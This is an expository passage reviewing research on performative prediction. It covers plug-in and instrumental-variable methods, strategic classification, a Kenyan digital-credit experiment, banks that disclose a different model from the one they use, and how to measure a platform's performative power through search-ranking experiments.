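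The method has two stages. The lender first deploys randomly drawn predictors and estimates μ by regression, then deploys a predictor with all parameters at zero to collect samples of z₀. It can then simulate the data for any candidate predictor and choose the one with the lowest loss. To come within Δ of the best possible loss, the method needs a number of samples proportional to d/Δ, where d is now the number of parameters, assuming the data have about as many dimensions. Generic search methods, which only try predictors and observe their loss, need about d²/Δ². With ten parameters and Δ = 0.01, these expressions equal 1,000 and 1,000,000, ignoring constant factors.

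Miller and colleagues found a similar gap in a credit simulator, where applicants adjust their features to get a better score. Their two-stage method needed a few thousand samples, while a generic search had not fully converged after a million. When they made the applicants' reactions too strong for their theory to apply, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy, while the generic search found nothing useful. But the simulated applicants shift their features in exact proportion to θ, so the straight-line assumption was true by construction.

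Drawing the predictors at random also gives some protection against a changing economy, because drift over time is then unrelated to which predictor is running. The samples of z₀ lack this protection because the lender collects them afterwards, so a recession between the two stages would shift the baseline. Mixing the zero predictor in among the others would avoid this.

For location families, Jagadeesan and colleagues also give an algorithm whose regret grows only as fast as √T. The number of parameters multiplies the regret but no longer appears in the exponent, so halving the average regret takes four times as many deployments whether there is one parameter or ten.

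### When a wrong model is good enough

Real reactions are unlikely to follow a straight line exactly. In *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, Lin and Zrnic (2023) study what happens when the lender uses a simple model anyway. The lender chooses a family of possible distribution maps indexed by a number or vector β, deploys various predictors, fits β to the resulting data, and picks the predictor that would be best if the fitted model were true.

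Two kinds of error can mislead it. Misspecification error, M, is the largest gap, over all predictors, between the true performative risk and the risk according to the best-fitting model with unlimited data. Statistical error, S, is the largest gap between that model and the one fitted to the actual sample. The forecast for any predictor is therefore wrong by at most M + S. The chosen predictor can be up to M + S worse than its forecast, and the truly best predictor can be up to M + S better than its own, which gives

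PR(chosen) − PR(best) ≤ 2(M + S).

A larger sample shrinks S, typically in proportion to 1/√n, and leaves M as it is.

Lin and Zrnic illustrate this with a single coin. The prediction θ is the forecast chance of heads, and it influences the true chance. Suppose the true chance is ½ + 0.1θ + 0.3θ², but the analyst assumes it is ½ + βθ. After trying predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1, the analyst would estimate β = 0.325 and choose θ = 0.96. This gives a loss of 0.117, compared with 0.100 at the best choice, θ = 1. The increase of 0.017 is much smaller than the 0.15 that the theorem allows.

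The model describes the effect of predictions much less accurately than it predicts outcomes. Under the model, raising the prediction from 0 to 0.5 adds 16 percentage points to the chance of heads, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds another 16. The true increases are 12.5 and 27.5 points. A lender using this method could therefore get a good predictor and still be badly wrong about how much its predictions change outcomes.

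Whether using the wrong model works better than searching without one depends on the amount of data and the number of parameters. The table assumes a lasting loss of 0.05 from misspecification and omits all constants, so only the pattern matters.

| Samples (n) | Wrong model: 0.05 + 1/√n | Search, d = 1: n^(−1/3) | Search, d = 10: n^(−1/12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
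| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.32 |

With one dimension, the search overtakes the model after a few thousand samples. With ten, it would need about 4 × 10¹⁵.

In Lin and Zrnic's simulations, the true reactions included a quadratic term that their linear model lacked. The extra loss fell quickly and then settled above zero, at a value that depended on the size of the quadratic term, while a generic search improved slowly. They also show that if all but a share p of the population behave as the fitted model predicts, the misspecification adds at most 4p to the extra loss, for losses between 0 and 1. This limit is only 0.04 when 1% of people deviate from the model, but at 25% it reaches 1, which is already the largest extra loss possible.

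Each sample in this method comes from a separately drawn predictor. If people reacted only to their own scores, a lender could use a different predictor for each applicant, but that would be an experiment with randomised predictions. If people react to a published rule, collecting 10,000 samples requires publishing 10,000 rules. A lender that publishes one rule a year gets only one sample a year, however many applications it receives.

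### Changes of rule as instruments

A published rule can also help show which features cause the outcome. *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (Harris, Ngo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a university that predicts applicants' college grades from their high school grades and their scores on the SAT, an admissions test. Family background affects all three, so an ordinary regression can attribute to the SAT an effect that is due to background. But if the university's rule gives the SAT more weight, applicants prepare for it more, whatever their background.

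Suppose the university raises the weight on high school grades, and applicants' average high school grade rises by 0.2 points and their later college grade by 0.1. Each additional point in high school grade then raises the college grade by 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 points. If more weight on the SAT raises scores by 40 points and leaves college grades unchanged, SAT scores have no effect of their own. When applicants' work on one feature also improves the other, the university has to solve for both effects together. Harris and colleagues do this with two-stage least squares. They regress the features on the deployed rules, regress the outcomes on the same rules, and divide the second set of coefficients by the first (in matrix form).

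The rule serves as an instrument, and it has to meet three conditions:

- it changes the features;
- it changes the outcome only through the features;
- the university chooses it independently of the applicants' backgrounds.

Harris and colleagues tested the method on simulated applicants modelled on 1,000 real students, setting the true effect of SAT scores on college grades to zero. Ordinary regression estimated that 100 extra SAT points raised college grades by about 0.05 points, and more data did not remove this error. The instrumental-variable estimate approached zero over 5,000 rounds, and its error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds.

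The second condition is hard for a lender to meet. A rule that gives more weight to savings may lead applicants to save more, but it also gives savers higher scores and therefore cheaper loans. If cheaper loans account for most of a two-point fall in defaults, the method will still attribute the whole fall to savings. It therefore works only where the prediction itself does not affect the outcome.

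The regression of outcomes on rules doesn't need this condition. It gives the total effect of changing the rule on average outcomes, whether through savings, interest rates or anything else. This is a more direct answer to the lender's question than the finished estimate. Harris and colleagues use the regression to find the rule that leads to the best outcomes. The rules must still be independent of applicants' circumstances. If a lender tightens its rule because a recession has begun, the regression mixes the rule's effect with the recession's, which is the same kind of problem as in comparing 12% with 15%.

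Random variation around a reasonable rule would ensure that independence. It requires a large sample because the error bound is proportional to 1/(σ²√T), where σ is the spread of the weights and T is the number of applicants, each of whom faces a newly drawn rule. Halving the spread requires 16 times as many applicants for the same bound. Harris and colleagues also assume that applicants know the full rule and respond rationally, that the burden of effort grows with its square, and that all the relationships are linear. They say that researchers need to check these assumptions in each setting before relying on the estimates.

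### Confidence intervals for retrained predictors

Many organisations deploy a predictor, retrain it on the data that follow, and deploy the result. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate confidence intervals for this process. This is difficult because errors in one predictor affect the data used to train the next. For example, if chance makes this year's predictor too harsh, borrowers react to it, and next year's data differ as a result.

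With one parameter, the variance of the error follows a simple rule. Let σ² be the variance that each new sample contributes, and let g be the change in the next retrained predictor for each unit of change in the deployed one. Then

V_(t+1) = σ² + g²V_t.

If g is 0.2, as it is for the coins with a feature, the inherited part adds only about 4% to the variance. If g is 0.8, the variance builds up to 2.8σ², and a 95% interval that ignored the inheritance would contain the true value only about 76% of the time.

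These intervals cover the predictor that the same rounds of retraining would have produced with unlimited data. After a further correction, they also cover the performatively stable predictor, which retraining would leave unchanged. They require a smooth loss function with enough curvature, and reactions weak enough for retraining to converge. They don't cover the performative effect, so a lender could estimate its stable predictor precisely without knowing how many defaults its predictions cause.

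But calculating the intervals requires an estimate of how the data respond to the predictor. Li and colleagues propose running slightly altered versions of the current predictor alongside it, one for each parameter, for example by setting slightly different prices in different local markets. The lender would learn the effect of small changes around its current rule, and because all the versions run at the same time, a nationwide recession would affect them all. With five parameters, the procedure needs six versions in every round, and the markets have to be alike. It also relies on a sufficiently flexible model of how the data distribution varies with the parameters.

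*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to predictors that are only partly updated in each round. Its theory assumes a fixed number of deployments with many records in each, which suits a public body that can change its policy only a few times. The paper tested the theory on a simulated population, on data modelled on a study of lessons that encourage pupils to believe they can improve, and on a router for language models that learns from the responses it has selected. Conventional intervals based on one round of fitting often missed the stable predictor, although they covered their own target about as often as they should.

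Zhang and colleagues provide intervals for several competing predictors at once, and for the plug-in method of Lin and Zrnic. A plug-in interval is centred on the predictor that would be best if the fitted model were true. For the single coin, it would narrow around 0.96 as the sample grew and eventually exclude the correct answer, 1, because it measures S but not M.

### Changing people and learning about them

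A model retrained on people who have reacted to predictions may also work poorly for other people. Rodemann and colleagues find that the more people in a sample change in response to predictions, the weaker the guarantee that a model trained on them will perform well in the wider population. Part of their bound depends on m/n, the share of the sample whose data changed, so a larger sample doesn't reduce that part unless the share falls too.

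One example uses German employment records on 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, the records of 1,816 of them (3%) had changed in at least one feature. With 95% confidence, a retrained model's loss in the whole population exceeds its loss in the sample by at most 0.30. Sampling accounts for 0.01 of this bound and the changed records for 0.29. A model that gave everybody a 50% chance of staying unemployed would have a loss of 0.69, so the 0.29 added by changes to 3% of the records is large.

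In a partly simulated exercise with another 41,585 people, the researchers assigned between 1% and 50% of them to job training, starting with those at highest predicted risk, and assumed that everyone who was trained found work. The bound on the worst-case error rose with the share in training, but an employment agency's actual forecasts might not deteriorate that much. The rise also isn't a reason to train fewer people if the training works.

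The trade-off concerns learning about the population in general. But reactions are the evidence for the effect of predictions, and a predictor that changed nobody's behaviour would provide no examples of a response. Rodemann and colleagues therefore recommend counting the reactions in every round and pooling the counts, which gives a closer estimate of how many people in the population will react.

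The count must include only reactions to predictions, but the German records contain no historical predictions. The 1,816 people include anyone whose file changed for any reason in the fortnight after losing a job. To find out how many changes the predictions caused, the agency would need files from similar people, over the same fortnight, at job centres not yet using the model.

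## Responses anticipated by a behavioural model and responses realised

Comparing deployments requires people to live under a rule before anyone learns its effects. A lender could avoid this if it knew in advance how applicants would react. The usual approach is to assume that people weigh the benefit of a better decision against the effort and expense of obtaining it, and then to calculate what they would do under each possible rule. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) traces this idea to macroeconomics. After Robert Lucas's influential critique of the field in the 1970s, economists tried to base forecasts of a policy's effects on assumptions about individual behaviour, which they called microfoundations.

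### Changing features to suit a rule

In strategic classification, a person with features x knows the rule f and chooses new features x′ to

maximise γf(x′) − c(x, x′).

Here f(x′) is 1 if the rule accepts her and 0 if it doesn't, γ is what acceptance is worth to her, and c(x, x′) is the cost of changing her features from x to x′. This cost is zero if she changes nothing and rises with the size of the change.

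Suppose a lender offers a cheaper loan to anyone with savings of at least $3,000. The cheaper loan is worth $400 to each applicant, and saving each extra dollar causes her inconvenience equivalent to losing 50 cents. For an applicant with $2,500, reaching the cut-off causes $250 of inconvenience, so she does it and comes out $150 ahead. For an applicant with $2,100, it would cause $450 of inconvenience, so she does nothing. Everyone who starts between $2,200 and $3,000 moves to exactly $3,000, because saving more would bring no further benefit.

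If 6,000 applicants have savings spread evenly between $0 and $6,000, then 3,000 of them already qualify and another 800 will make sure they do. The lender can therefore forecast 3,800 cheaper loans. It can also forecast that a cut-off of $3,800 would lead to 3,000 cheaper loans, all to people who started with at least $3,000. It can make both forecasts before applying either rule to anyone. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, an institution that knew the distribution map well enough to simulate it could retrain its model as often as it liked without interacting with the real world.

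These forecasts concern only features, not whether a cheaper loan makes repayment more likely. They also depend on people making the calculation correctly, which researchers usually assume, according to Fybish and Susnjak. One of their examples is a hospital patient who exaggerates her symptoms at discharge because she knows that high-risk patients get extra follow-up care. Some patients may well do this, but probably few know exactly how much they must exaggerate to be classed as high-risk.

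### What exact calculation implies

Jagadeesan and colleagues argue that a model in which everyone knows the rule and responds perfectly leads to three kinds of implausible conclusion.

One problem with the behavioural model is that it predicts jumps in behaviour. In the example, 800 people have savings of exactly $3,000 and nobody has between $2,200 and $3,000. With a yes-or-no rule and any cost function of this kind, it is provable that either nobody responds or the distribution of features has a jump. Allowing costs to differ between people, or responses to be only approximately optimal, doesn't remove the problem.

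Real data often look smoother than the model predicts. In a 2003 dataset of US credit scores, which run from 300 to 850, lenders commonly required a score of 620 for their best rates, yet the distribution has no jump there. Yelp rounds restaurants' ratings to the nearest half star, which gives restaurants a reason to buy fake reviews, but ratings don't pile up just above the rounding points. Scores in New York's high school exit exams did pile up above the pass marks, because teachers knew the marks and could adjust the scores while grading. The jumps disappeared after the state reformed grading in 2012. Borrowers and restaurants may still respond to the rules, but not with the precision that the model requires.

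Stable rules can also vanish. Suppose that applicants who had at least $3,000 before they heard of the rule will all repay, that the others will all default, and that saving more to qualify does not affect whether they repay. A cut-off of $3,800 then separates the two groups perfectly. It is also performatively stable, because the data it produces contain nobody between $3,000 and $3,800, so no other cut-off would fit them better. Now suppose that a random 10% of applicants ignore the rule. Eighty good borrowers remain between $3,000 and $3,800, and a lender that retrains its model will lower the cut-off to $3,000 to include them. But 720 applicants who will default then raise their savings to $3,000, so the lender has to move the cut-off again, and no cut-off is stable any more. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that stable rules break down in this way whenever any positive share of people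 does not respond.

The standard model also leads to harsh rules. At a cut-off of $3,800, the 800 good borrowers who start between $3,000 and $3,800 pay an average of $200 each to qualify. Researchers use the term *social burden* for the average cost that deserving people must bear to be accepted. Jagadeesan and colleagues compare the standard model with a broad class of alternatives in which nobody spends more on changing her features than acceptance is worth to her. The optimal rule under the standard model imposes at least as much burden as the optimal rule under any of these alternatives. A lender that overestimates its applicants' skill at gaming will therefore tend to set a rule that imposes higher costs on honest applicants.

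### Imperfect responses

In their proposed *noisy response* model, each person still weighs benefits and costs, but with a slightly wrong idea of the rule. If the rule's parameters are θ, each person responds optimally to θ + ξ, where ξ is random noise with mean zero.

If the cut-off is again $3,000, an applicant with $2,500 who believes it is $2,900 saves another $400, and the lender still turns her down. If she believes it is $3,100, she saves $600 and qualifies with $100 to spare. An applicant with $2,250 who believes it is $3,100 thinks she needs $850 more and gives up, although she would have profited from saving the $750 she actually needed. Across many applicants, these errors spread savings smoothly around the cut-off. Stable rules then exist even if some people don't respond, and the best cut-off is less demanding than under the standard model. As the errors shrink to zero, the model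 reduces to the standard one.

To forecast the response to any rule, the lender now needs only the cost function and the size of the noise, σ. That is much less to learn than the whole distribution map, but the forecast depends on getting both right. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest learning them by gathering information about individuals, which would let the lender find its best rule without deploying any.

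### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured such costs in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* and tested the resulting rule on people who had a reason to game it. They know of no earlier test of this kind.

Their experiment imitated digital credit, in which an app decides how much to lend a person based on how they use their phone. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. Borrowers and criminals have good reason to study how the apps decide. One fraudster spent several months working out a lender's approval rules with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so their app paid people according to what it predicted about them, such as whether they had a high income. The participants were 1,557 adults in Nairobi who owned smartphones.

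The researchers assumed that each person has a natural level x₀ of every behaviour, such as the number of texts she sends in a week, and that moving away from it costs her ½c(x − x₀)². If the rule pays β for each unit of the behaviour, she maximises βx − ½c(x − x₀)². The best choice is

x = x₀ + β/c.

To estimate x₀, the researchers observed people in control weeks, when payments didn't depend on phone use. To estimate c, they randomly assigned each person a reward or penalty for a single behaviour in other weeks, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The more a behaviour changed for each cent on offer, the lower its c. Texts were easy to manipulate, with a c of 0.035, compared with 0.48 for outgoing calls. According to the formula, a reward of one cent each would lead to about 29 more texts or two more outgoing calls a week.

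In the last weeks of the experiment, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings for being classified as a particular type of person. Participants were randomly assigned either an ordinary rule or one designed to have the smallest error after people had responded to it. Whether they saw the formula was also random. The ordinary rule came from LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors. For income, it deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent and added 0.625 cents for each outgoing call. The second rule deducted 0.107 cents for each text, plus another 0.121 cents if it was sent in the evening, and added 0.542 cents for each outgoing call.

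Gaming makes a rule less accurate because people differ in how easily they can change their behaviour. If everyone sent 11 fewer texts a week, the researchers could correct for it by changing the constant in the formula. But someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change her behaviour as someone at the 10th. Once texts affect payments, the number of texts partly reflects this ability, and so becomes a worse guide to income.

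The table gives the typical error in dollars, averaged over all the characteristics that the app tried to guess. The error is the gap between what the app paid a person and what it should have paid her given her true characteristic. (More exactly, it is the square root of the average squared gap.)

| | Ordinary rule | Anticipating rule |
|---|---|---|
| Applied to behaviour in control weeks | 3.66 | 3.74 |
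| Model's forecast if people saw the formula | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Actual error, formula hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Actual error, formula shown | 4.64 | 4.13 |

When participants saw the formula, the anticipating rule's error was 11% smaller than the ordinary rule's (statistically significant, p = 0.021). Showing people the ordinary formula raised its error by 23%. An institution that switched from a hidden ordinary rule to a published anticipating rule would have seen its error rise by only 9%. For income alone, the anticipating rule's advantage was 5%, which could easily have been due to chance.

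### Choosing a rule and measuring a response

The behavioural model correctly identified the anticipating rule as the better one, and its forecast for that rule was close, but its forecast for the ordinary rule was badly wrong. It predicted that gaming would raise the ordinary rule's error by $4.12 compared with the control weeks, but the actual rise was $0.98. It forecast an advantage of $3.76 for the anticipating rule, about seven times the actual $0.51. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that the model is better at ranking rules than at forecasting the errors of easily gamed ones. A lender could therefore have used it to choose between the two rules, but would have greatly overestimated the damage from gaming.

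The forecasts were also sensitive to how much the researchers assumed people differ in gaming ability. When they left out differences that technical skills didn't explain, the model predicted the rules' errors no better than assuming that nobody would respond. When they assumed very large differences, it did worse than that. They had to choose a value partly by rule of thumb, and checked it against actual behaviour several weeks into the final stage.

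The average advantage of 11% may be higher than other institutions should expect. According to the 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, the researchers chose characteristics partly because the ordinary and anticipating rules for them differed enough to compare. They note that such characteristics tend to be more sensitive to manipulation than randomly chosen ones.

The experiment also leaves out the effect of predictions on outcomes. The researchers measured most characteristics, including income, in a survey at the start, and sending fewer texts could not change the answers. They could therefore judge every payment against a known truth. A real lender has no such fixed truth, because its own decision may affect repayment.

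### Estimating costs from what people did

The Kenyan study assumes the form of people's choices and estimates the costs from their behaviour, a middle course between assuming a response and trying every rule. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, had already shown how to calculate manipulation-proof predictions when the costs are known. *Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction* (2024) estimates the costs by comparing the population before and after exposure to a model, again assuming that people maximise benefit minus cost.

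In the savings example, a lender that introduced the $3,000 cut-off would see that people with between $2,200 and $3,000 had disappeared from the data. It could infer that applicants will save up to $800 more for a benefit of $400. This fits a cost of 50 cents for each dollar, but it fits equally well a cost that grows with the square of the distance, as in the Kenyan model, if that cost also reaches $400 at a distance of $800. Both versions predict the same responses if the lender moves the cut-off, but different responses if it makes the cheaper loan worth $800. Applicants would then save up to $1,600 more with the constant cost per dollar, but only up to about $1,130 more with the squared cost. The lender would need data from at least two levels of benefit to tell the two versions apart.

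The lender would also have to assume that the applicants missing from below the cut-off are the same people as the extra applicants at it. Some of the missing applicants might have stopped applying, while other people with the same savings came from another bank. Records that follow individuals would settle this, but a lender usually has no record of people's savings before they apply.

If a rule is already in use, the lender can't observe natural behaviour directly, but the appendix to the Kenyan study describes a way to estimate it. Suppose people send 50 texts a week under a rule that pays 0.2 cents per text, and small random changes to the payment show that each extra 0.1 cents adds three texts. The rule accounts for six texts, so people would naturally send 44. This calculation extrapolates a line measured near 0.2 cents to zero, so it depends more on the form of the model than direct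 observation does. In the experiment, responses were roughly proportional to the size of the incentive, but people reacted less to penalties than to rewards.

Asking people how they or others would respond is cheaper than an experiment but much less informative. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the incentives. The costs implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. For seven behaviours in the appendix, the measured costs varied by a factor of about 100, but the survey costs varied by a factor of only about 1.5. Even so, an income rule designed with the survey costs had a forecast error of $3.64, compared with $3.88 for an ordinary rule and $3.59 for one that used the measured costs. Using the survey costs did not improve predictions of intelligence. These errors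 come from simulations that use the experiment's model of behaviour, so they don't show how the survey-based rules would have performed on real people.

### Gaming and improvement

Some responses to a rule are worth encouraging because they improve outcomes. A lender's rule that rewards saving will reduce defaults if savings help borrowers through a bad month. But if careful people both save more and repay more, and saving itself doesn't affect repayment, the rule will increase savings and leave defaults unchanged. A model of borrowers' costs and benefits forecasts the same extra savings in both cases, so the lender can't use it to determine whether those savings will reduce defaults.

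Miller, Milli and Hardt made this argument in general form in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020). They define improvement as a change in features that also changes the outcome, and gaming as one that doesn't. They then prove that any procedure for designing rules that encourage improvement must solve a non-trivial causal inference problem. The idea of the proof is that such a procedure could be used to answer causal questions. Someone who wanted to know whether savings affect repayment could use it to design a rule that improves repayment, then check whether the rule rewarded saving. A procedure that always got this right would have to contain the causal knowledge already, or obtain it from an experiment or further assumptions.

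Data on features before and after a deployment are therefore not enough, however well they fit the behavioural model. The lender also needs evidence about outcomes, for example from rule changes that serve as instruments. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the Kenyan study, explains that its model doesn't apply to behaviour that causes the outcome, such as when a student studies for a test and learns something.

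### Reactions before a rule applies

Any comparison of behaviour before and after a rule requires the "before" data to be free of its influence. Econometricians call this the no-anticipation assumption. If a rule starts at time g, the average outcome at every earlier time must be the same as it would have been if the rule were never going to start:

E[Y_t(g)] = E[Y_t(never)] for every t before g.

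In the earlier example, giving savings a weight of 0.5 raises borrowers' average savings from $2,000 to $2,300. Suppose the lender announces this change in January and applies it in July, but savings have already reached $2,200 by June. If the lender used June as its baseline, it would find a rise of $100 instead of $300. It would then forecast savings of $2,400 at a weight of 1 instead of $2,600.

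Announcements can also change who applies and when. For example, a lender might have 1,000 applicants a month, of whom 12% default. It announces a stricter rule starting next month, and 200 risky applicants apply this month instead of next. If 30% of them default, this month's default rate is 15% (180 of 1,200 borrowers). Next month's is 7.5% (60 of 800), although nobody has become more likely to repay.

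The lender can leave out the months around the change and take its baseline from before the announcement. But a longer gap leaves more time for the economy to change too. A comparison with branches that still use the old rule helps only if customers there don't expect the new one. If they know their branch will switch next year, they may start saving now, and the measured effect will be too small.

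People can also anticipate a rule that nobody has announced. Björkegren and colleagues cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which one of the five most common reasons for keeping savings in a mobile account was to qualify for a larger digital loan. If a lender there began to use savings in its scores, its historical data would already contain a response to that rule. The experiment gave participants little chance to react early, because everyone received the same notification each week and learned which behaviour the app would reward only after accepting that week's challenge.

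### The published rule and the rule in use

People respond to what they believe about a rule, and those beliefs may be wrong. When participants in the Kenyan experiment saw a formula, 75% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction it rewarded. When they knew only what the app was meant to predict, 39% were. For example, people in this second group who wanted to look like high earners appeared to send more texts and make fewer calls, the opposite of what the formula rewarded, although the estimates for texts and calls were imprecise.

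An institution could exploit this gap deliberately. Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, study a bank that publishes a simple scoring model and uses a different one to set the terms of its loans. They write θ_D for the disclosed model and θ_M for the one in use, and define the decoupled performative risk as

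DPR(θ_D, θ_M) = E[ℓ(Z; θ_M)], where Z comes from D(θ_D).

The data depend on the model the bank discloses, which may not be the model it uses to make predictions. If the bank uses the model it discloses, its risk is the ordinary performative risk. If it can use a different one, it has more options, so it can never do worse than under honest disclosure.

In one example, the coins with a feature X become loan applicants. The chance of repayment is ½ + μX + εθ_D X, where θ_D is the value the bank publishes, and the bank predicts ½ + θ_M X, where θ_M is the value it uses. With μ and ε both at 0.2, as before, the best honest choice, with θ_D and θ_M equal, is still one third, which gives a squared loss of 0.183. If the bank instead publishes 0.5 and uses 0.3, applicants with X = +1 repay 80% of the time, as the bank predicts, and its loss falls to 0.16.

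Suppose an investigator obtains the model in use and doesn't know that the bank published another. Under an earlier model with θ = 0, applicants with X = +1 repaid 70% of the time. The investigator would divide the rise of 0.10 by 0.3, the value in the model in use, and estimate ε at 0.33. The correct calculation divides by 0.5, the value that applicants saw, and gives 0.2. Even with complete access to a bank's internal system, an investigator therefore can't measure how customers respond without a record of what the bank told them.

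Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues also propose a *deception cost* that measures how much users suffer from the mismatch. They find that users remain poorly protected even when an institution takes this cost into account, for instance because it worries about its reputation, and they argue for regulation.

Their framework assumes that the data depend only on the disclosed model, which is too simple for a lender. Applicants may arrange their savings to suit the published rule, but the rule in use sets their interest rate and so can affect repayment. The data then depend on both models, and to separate their effects an investigator has to vary one while holding the other fixed. The Kenyan experiment varied disclosure alone by randomly choosing who saw the formula. In its hidden condition, participants saw the same screen whichever rule determined their payment, so their beliefs stayed fixed while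 the rule varied.

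## Measuring a platform's effect from outside

The researchers in Kenya ran their own app, so they could decide who saw which rule. A competition authority that wants to know how far a search engine can redirect shoppers has no such control. It can't change the ranking algorithm and may not know what the algorithm is designed to achieve. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a quantity that such an investigator could still measure. A platform's performative power is the largest average change that it could cause among its users with a given set of actions:

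P = max over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here U is the set of users and F is the set of actions. The value z(u) is user u's current data, z_f(u) is what her data would be if the platform took action f, and dist measures how far apart the two are. The sum runs over all users.

Suppose z is a viewer's weekly hours of cooking videos, and a video platform could switch to either of two new recommendation algorithms. The first would add two hours for half of the viewers and subtract two hours for the rest. The second would add one hour for everybody. The average size of the change is two hours under the first algorithm and one hour under the second, so the platform's performative power is the larger of the two, two hours.

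An investigator who tests only the second algorithm finds an effect of one hour. This is a lower bound on performative power, because the largest possible effect can't be smaller than the one measured. An experiment on the first algorithm would find an average effect of zero, because the gains and losses cancel. A small measured effect doesn't prove that a platform has little power, since the investigator may have tested the wrong action or missed opposing reactions.

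The investigator has to choose the actions in F sensibly. Any search engine could return blank pages and so reduce clicks to zero, but counting that action would make every search engine look equally powerful. The choice of users also matters, because a change that barely affects viewers might force video makers to rework everything they produce.

The usual measures of market power are a firm's market share and how far it can raise its price above its costs. Both are hard to apply to a free service with no obvious market boundary, but performative power requires neither a price nor a boundary. A high score does not necessarily indicate harm, because a search engine that moved everyone to better websites would also score highly. Hardt and colleagues therefore suggest using the measure to flag cases for further investigation.

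### Learning and steering

A platform can lower its prediction error by learning, which means fitting its predictor to people as they are. It can also do so by steering, which means choosing a predictor partly because people will become more predictable in response. For example, a video platform that rewards creators for consistency makes the popularity of their next video easier to forecast.

Performative power limits what steering can add. Let θ_L be the predictor that best fits the data from some past deployment, and θ* the performatively optimal one. If moving a data point by one unit changes the loss by at most L, then

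PR(θ_L) ≤ PR(θ*) + 4LP.

No deployment moves people by more than P on average from where they are now, so the data from any two deployments are at most 2P apart. The loss of any fixed predictor therefore differs by at most 2LP between them. On the old data, θ_L does at least as well as θ*. When each predictor is instead evaluated on the data it produces itself, the loss of θ_L can rise by at most 2LP and the loss of θ* can fall by at most 2LP, so the loss of θ_L is at most 4LP higher than that of θ*.

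A platform with no power can thus do no better than ordinary machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a platform to a price taker, a firm too small to influence the market price. A powerful platform may also have little to gain from steering. In the example of coins with a feature, predictors with θ between −0.5 and 0.5 can change the outcomes of at most 10% of coins, so P is 0.1. With L equal to 1, the limit is 0.4. Learning from the data at θ = 0 leads to a loss of 0.194, and the best predictor has a loss of 0.183, so steering lowers the loss by only 0.011.

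Competition reduces performative power in a simple model of applicants who change their features at a cost. In the earlier savings example, nobody would save more than $800 extra to get a cheaper loan worth $400 to them. If applicants could get a loan worth $300 elsewhere without saving, the lender's offer would be worth only $100 more, and they would save at most $200 extra to get it. Hardt and colleagues show that when two firms offer identical services and refuse to run at a loss, each firm's power is zero in equilibrium. The firms could regain power by colluding, so an investigator who measured each firm separately might miss what they could do together.

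### The causal effect of position

Platforms that rank things offer an easy action to study, which is to swap the top two items. Let Y₀(u) be 1 if viewer u clicks the top item when it is in its usual place, and Y₁(u) be 1 if she clicks that same item after it has traded places with the second. Both are 0 otherwise. The causal effect of position is

β = |(1/|U|) Σ E[Y₁(u) − Y₀(u)]|.

Hardt and colleagues prove that P ≥ β under two conditions. First, the set of actions must include a change to the ranking scores that is large enough to swap the top two items for every user at once. Second, there must be no interference, meaning that the ranking one user sees doesn't affect what another user does. This condition is needed because the theorem concerns a swap for everyone, while an experiment swaps the items only for some people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner think the no-interference condition is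 reasonable for clicks over a short period, because users don't generally see each other's clicks. It is less plausible for purchases of something scarce, such as concert tickets.

The theorem lets an investigator reuse existing estimates. Narayanan and Kalyanam had studied search advertising, where a small difference in an advertiser's score can decide which advert comes first. They used a regression discontinuity design and found that moving from second place to first added 0.0048 clicks per display, or only about one extra click in every 208 displays. Hardt and colleagues take this as a lower bound on the search engine's power and point out that it is 21% of the usual click rate in second place. Because the design compares adverts with nearly equal scores, the bound strictly applies only to searches where the contest for first place was close.

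### Rearranging search results

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service. Google had moved rival services down its search results and displayed its own in prominent boxes. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measures, without Google's help, how much such changes redirect clicks.

The experiment used a purpose-built extension for the Chrome browser. Whenever a participant searched on Google, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds while it applied a randomly chosen arrangement. It left some pages unchanged. On others it swapped the first and second results, the first and third, or the second and third; hid the shopping box; hid the box and the top adverts; or hid both and swapped the first two results. Repeated searches got the same arrangement, so that participants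 wouldn't see the results jump around. The extension recorded the position of each click but not what people had searched for.

The experiment ran from September 2023 to January 2024 with 85 participants, who made 56,971 clicks. The researchers discarded data from each person's first four days, when they might have been conscious of taking part, and from pages that the extension couldn't read reliably. This left 45,625 clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

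On an unchanged page, the first result received 43% of clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, it received 24%. The table shows how much of the first result's share of clicks was lost under each change, as a proportion of that share. The extension could hide boxes and adverts but not add them, so the researchers worked out the effect of adding them by comparing pages that still had them with pages where it had hidden them.

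| Change | Searches included | Clicks lost by the first result |
|---|---|---|
| Down one place | All Google searches | 44% |
| Down two places | All Google searches | about 63% |
| Shopping box added | Those with a box | 23% |
| Box and adverts added | Those with a box | 44% |
| Down one place, box added | Those with a box | 53% |
| Down one place, box and adverts added | Those with a box | 66% |

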